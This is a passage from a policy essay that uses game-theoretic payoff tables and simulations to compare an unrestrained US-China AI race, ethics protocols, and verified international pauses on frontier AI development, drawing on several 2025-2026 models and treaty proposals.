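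The draft treaty allows stronger measures. Its members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but could go on to disrupt a project that seemed close to building superintelligence. Barnett thinks this might require military force in extreme cases. He expects leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI to be willing to enforce the rules on others. Their willingness makes the threat more believable, but it would not make a strike on a nuclear power any safer. An agreement between the United States and China would be less risky if each deterred the other by threatening to resume development, and if both used sanctions and chip controls against weaker states.

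The countries could also let each other withdraw openly. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. An open withdrawal would still end the pause, but it would give the other country more warning than a secret breakout. Nuclear agreements have had mixed success. Russian and American inspectors checked each other's weapons for decades, even in times of great tension, but Russia suspended its part in the last of these treaties in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026.

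### Whether governments are losing the ability to restrain AI

Barnett warns that governments may decide to restrain AI only after they have lost the means to do so. Training a frontier model can now take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, mostly in large data centres. After training, anyone with the model's weights can run it on a handful of chips. To stop people from using a dangerous model, a government would then have to monitor far more places.

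Deleting the model might not help. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. A government that destroyed every copy could not prove that it had. If the model could also do AI research, it might help create more dangerous successors without another large training run. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to stop development before this point, so its limits may already be out of date because companies are rushing to automate their research.

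Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify a clear point of no return. He works at MIRI, which wants governments to halt development. Another observer might reasonably expect better verification tools to keep a halt possible for longer. But some changes, such as the release of a dangerous model or the discovery of a better algorithm, are almost impossible to reverse.

Governments could keep the option of a pause open at fairly low cost without agreeing to one now. Barnett suggests they record where large stocks of chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. They could also pay for research on monitoring and tell each other where their main data centres are.

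His proposal to keep chip production concentrated is harder to carry out. Export controls on chipmaking equipment can slow the spread of factories, but Huawei and SMIC already design and manufacture AI chips in China, so inspectors could not count the world's AI chips without Chinese cooperation.

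## The options compared on the same numbers

In the running example, each course has a payoff for the country that chooses it and a probability of catastrophe for everyone.

| Course | What happens | Arithmetic | Payoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | Both countries race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | **1.0** | 40% |
| Unilateral restraint | The rival keeps racing | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | **0.6** | 20% |
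| Unilateral restraint | The rival pauses too | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | **2.5** | 10% |
| Unverified agreement | Both keep it | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | **2.5** | 10% |
| Unverified agreement | Both cheat | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | **1.0** | 40% |
| Ethics protocols | Both follow them while racing | 0.7 × 3 − 0.8 | **1.3** | 30% |
| Verified agreement | Both comply | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 − 0.86 | **1.64** | 10% |

The 0.86 is the cost of the least monitoring that deters cheating at the start of a pause. The figure for protocols assumes they cut the risk of a two-sided race from 40 to 30 percent. It leaves out the burden of complying, which would cancel the benefit if it reached 0.3.

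An unverified agreement that holds gives the best result in the table, but each country does better by cheating, and if both cheat they are racing again. A self-interested government should therefore expect the most from verified restraint, followed by protocols, and should expect an unverified agreement to do no better than a race. It would prefer an unverified agreement to a verified one only if it thought the unverified one was at least 43 percent likely to hold, or 55 percent if it expected to be the one deceived when the agreement failed.

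Protocols can't match an agreement that holds. Even if they removed all the danger from a two-sided race, each country would get only 3 − 0.8, or 2.2. To match verified restraint, protocols would have to cut the risk from 40 percent to about 19 percent.

Countries with no chance of winning control would rank the options differently. A third country that values survival at 1 and cares about nothing else gets 0.9 when both rivals pause, 0.8 when only one holds back, 0.7 when both race under protocols and 0.6 when both race without them. Much of the world would therefore prefer one rival holding back alone to both racing under protocols, even though holding back alone is the worst option for the country that does it.

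### Thresholds that change the game

Two probabilities largely determine whether restraint makes sense: the risk when one country races, *a*, and the risk when both do, *b*.

If *b* rises above about 53 percent and the other inputs stay the same, holding back alone is better than joining the race, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken. If *a* rises above 34 percent instead, a mutual pause is better than racing alone, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma.

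The 53 percent figure rises with *a*, because a more dangerous rival makes holding back less safe. In general, joining the race is better when *b* is below (1.4 + *a*)/3. If both risks are high enough, each country should pause whatever the other does:

| Risk with one racing | Risk with both racing | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
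| 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Trust dilemma |
| 40% | 65% | 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | Each does better to pause |

In the trust dilemma, an unverified agreement can hold if the sides trust each other enough. In chicken, even a verified agreement is weak, because a threat to resume racing after a violation is not believable.

Ethics protocols can even raise the risk of catastrophe in a game of chicken. Suppose the risk is 60 percent if both countries race and 20 percent if only one does. A country facing a rival determined to race would hold back, leaving a 20 percent risk. If protocols then cut both risks by a quarter, racing would be worth 0.85 to the country and holding back 0.65, so it would race too, and the risk would rise from 20 to 45 percent.

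### Global risk when countries pause

In the running example, a country that pauses never restarts. Gan also simulates temporary pauses at the start of a fast takeoff, using separate assumptions about danger. In these simulations, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, 27 percent if both pause for 12 months and 7 percent if both pause for 24 months.

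In the simulation, the follower's cooperation seems to add little in the first year because its models are still too weak to be dangerous. Most of the benefit comes from the leader's safety research. But a leader that pauses alone has used up its lead by month 12 and must restart development or fall behind, while two countries that pause together can keep pausing. Each additional month then brings a smaller gain, with the risk at 2.3 percent after a 36-month pause and 1.5 percent after 48 months.

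These low figures depend on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere. If the follower also continues until it finishes, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent. The risk is this high because the follower's AI still has to pass through the most dangerous levels of capability, and the follower has built up safety knowledge at only half the leader's normal rate.

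| | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger continues until both finish | Danger ends when one finishes, but a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 94% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% | 26% |

Better safety work by the follower would reduce the risk here too. After a 12-month pause by the leader alone, the risk falls from 94 to 62 percent if the follower matches the leader's normal rate of safety learning, or to 47 percent if it adopts half of the leader's findings. A pause without shared safety research could therefore be a bad choice for the world unless somebody can stop the follower's project.

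Pausing alone can lower global risk and still look like a bad choice for the country that does it. In the running example, a country that holds back while its rival races saves 0.6 in costs and gains 0.2 from a better chance of survival, but gives up control worth 1.2. It ends up 0.4 worse off than if both had raced, while its rival gains 2.2. Neither country's payoff includes the added safety for everyone else.

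A country can give up much less by pausing temporarily. Suppose a pause cuts the risk from 40 to 20 percent, and the country then bears the usual development cost of 0.8 to finish its AI. The pause is worthwhile if the country can still expect at least 31 percent of control, compared with 50 percent in a race. If the pause cuts the risk from 80 to 29 percent, as in the simulation, it is worthwhile even for a country that expects to lose all control. A government that refuses such a pause probably thinks the race is much less dangerous than assumed here, or values control more highly.

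### When a moratorium serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models two self-interested countries that each choose to race or to pause, and finds that both may prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Winning safely is worth 1, and in the winner-takes-all version, losing safely is worth 0. Each country loses *C* in a catastrophe.

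Two evenly matched countries each have a 50 percent chance of winning if they make the same choice. In the main version of the model, a country that races against a paused rival has an 82 percent chance. If *C* is 3, racing alone is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or 0.33, which is less than the 0.5 from a mutual pause. The formulas give these payoffs for three values of *C*:

| Cost of a catastrophe, *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Best choice |
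|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pause |

A mutual pause is stable once *C* is above about 1.6. Above about 8.9, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Between those values, the countries are in a trust dilemma. At a *C* of 3, for example, a country should pause if its rival is more than about 48 percent likely to pause.

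The first threshold comes from this condition:

*C* > *W* × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/σ)) × *r*/0.15 − 1

*W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, *r* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The threshold of 1.6 assumes *W* = 1, *r* = 0.5 and σ = 0.1. Either doubling σ or lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the threshold to about 0.8. A government is therefore more likely to accept a moratorium if it doubts that a sprint would succeed or that winning would bring complete control.

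The running example seems much less favourable to restraint, largely because a catastrophe there is only a little worse than losing. Before costs, full control is worth 5, losing control to the rival is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Rescaling those values so that winning is worth 1 and losing 0 gives a *C* of only 0.25. An extra loss of 7 in every catastrophe would raise *C* to 2, and beyond that point pausing is always better in the running example. The two models therefore differ more in how bad they assume a catastrophe would be than in strategy.

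A large gap between the rivals makes a moratorium harder. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. The follower can raise its chance from 10 to 33 percent by racing while the leader pauses, so it will join a mutual pause only if *C* is above about 3.7. The leader is willing to pause alone once *C* is above about 1.0. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

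In Gan's game, too, a follower with poor prospects is harder to keep in an agreement. Cooperation lasts until month 18.9 of the pause if the leader expects half of control in a race, until month 10.8 if it expects 55 percent, and until month 2.9 if it expects 60 percent. A wider lead would also give the leader more time to respond to cheating, so the growth in the American lead in late 2026 could either help or hinder an agreement.

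The argument that governments are coming to see *C* as high enough is weaker than the model itself. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, American opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and new government safety institutes. These show that people are concerned about AI, but not that governments are willing to give up a lead, and American polls reveal little about what Chinese leaders think. Trump has also revoked the executive order they cite. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

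Other models support the general result. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) compares the shared loss from hurried development with what a country can expect to gain by hurrying alone. That gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second, and *x* is a careful country's chance of beating a hurried one. If *x* = 0.2 and *A* − *B* = 4, the gain is 1.2. A shared loss below 1.2 produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a higher one produces a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. These models show that self-interest doesn't always favour racing, but they don't show that the real losses are large enough to discourage it.

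### Combining the options

Governments can also combine these options or pursue them one after another. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that democratic governments should avoid overregulating AI now while building the ability to regulate it well later. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures.

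AI companies and their employees have also supported conditional restraint. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had rejected an immediate pause by a single laboratory. Anthropic said a credible slowdown would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify each other's compliance. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the July statement by AI company employees on tools for slowing development.

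Adopting protocols now can prevent an agreement on restraint later, because protocols that cut every racing risk by a quarter also make a pause more tempting to break. In the running example, with those protocols in place, deterring a breakout would lower each country's payoff by 1.31, more than the 1.2 that it would gain from the pause, so neither would agree.

This is not a good reason to reject protocols. Rejecting them to keep a verified pause possible means giving up a certain 1.3 for either 1.0 from a race or 1.64 from the pause, which makes sense only if the pause is more than about 47 percent likely. A better solution is to combine protocols with research that makes verification cheaper. If monitoring cost 0.66, half of Gan's figure, the pause would be worth 1.84 even with protocols in place, and cooperation could last for about 20 months.

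Safety measures help an agreement most if they apply only while both countries comply, because they then make cooperation safer without making a race more attractive. Gan's proposal for equal safety research works this way, and it still extends the agreement even if verifying the research raises monitoring costs by up to 27 percent. But in practice, a government would be foolish to abandon useful precautions just because its rival had cheated.

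A leader could instead pause alone first, hoping its rival will join. At Gan's standard price for monitoring, an agreement needs a response window of at least 6.9 months. A leader that starts with 12 months and pauses while its rival advances will fall below that after about five months. Meanwhile, it can gain safety knowledge and show goodwill, but if it waits much longer for its rival to join, its lead may be too small to protect it under the agreement. A short pause with a published end date and clear conditions for extending it would therefore be safer than an open-ended one.

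The chance of cooperation may also fall as AGI gets closer. In a version of the RAND model where countries choose a fixed policy and collect benefits from AI until AGI arrives, the benefits of careful development can offset the temptation to hurry. Suppose hurrying alone has a net advantage of 0.5 when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10 percent in each round, careful development has to yield only about 0.06 more per round to keep both countries cooperating. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to yield 0.5 more. This favours agreeing on terms before either country thinks it is about to reach AGI.

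Domestic rules can exist alongside an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes American regulation as well as the international Plan A. Domestic audits could prepare companies for foreign inspections, but some rules that slow only the leader could raise global risk while its rival keeps racing. A government could start with records, audits and more safety research, and leave strict speed limits to an international agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence could allow time for cooperation on making AI safer, though they warn that too much hostility could make cooperation impossible.

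### What the models leave out

Gan, Roussel and colleagues, and Abraham and colleagues all model two countries. In the running example, suppose a third country might win control while the United States and China pause, leaving each of them with 0.6 instead of 2.5 before monitoring costs. A verified pause would then be better than a race only if the chance of the third country winning was below about one-third. The United States and China could reduce that chance by limiting other countries' access to chips, but those countries would have reasons to resist. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium.

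In all three models, each country is also a single decision-maker. A president who will soon leave office may suffer most of the political damage from a pause and get little credit for avoiding a disaster years later. Companies may lobby against an agreement that benefits the country as a whole, or voters may demand one that their leaders don't want. Roussel and colleagues call these domestic contests "nested games" and suggest them for future work.

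These models also leave out mistakes, which is an important omission. Their governments know the payoffs, while real ones must estimate them and may disagree. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if one government puts the harm from a catastrophe at 3 and its rival puts it at 1, the rival will race. If the first government pauses because it wrongly believes that its rival sees the same danger, it gets −0.19, compared with −0.03 if it races. The governments in Gan's model also care only about average payoffs, so they treat a 40 percent chance of losing 3 as no worse than a certain loss of 1.2.

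These calculations may also miss how real competitors react to falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated game in which unsafe development earns more each round but adds to the risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe earn 59 each, while two who are always unsafe earn 68 each if they avoid disaster. Safety is therefore better for both once the total risk passes about 13 percent, but players who fell behind still tended to take risks. A government that loses its lead during a pause might do the same, even if waiting has the higher expected payoff.

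Restraint could be easier than this comparison suggests, because the comparison leaves out some factors. Gan considers one round of decisions at a time, but countries that expect to keep renewing an agreement have more to lose by cheating. Abraham and colleagues note that hurried development could cause small accidents and a public backlash, which might slow a country enough to cancel the advantage of hurrying.
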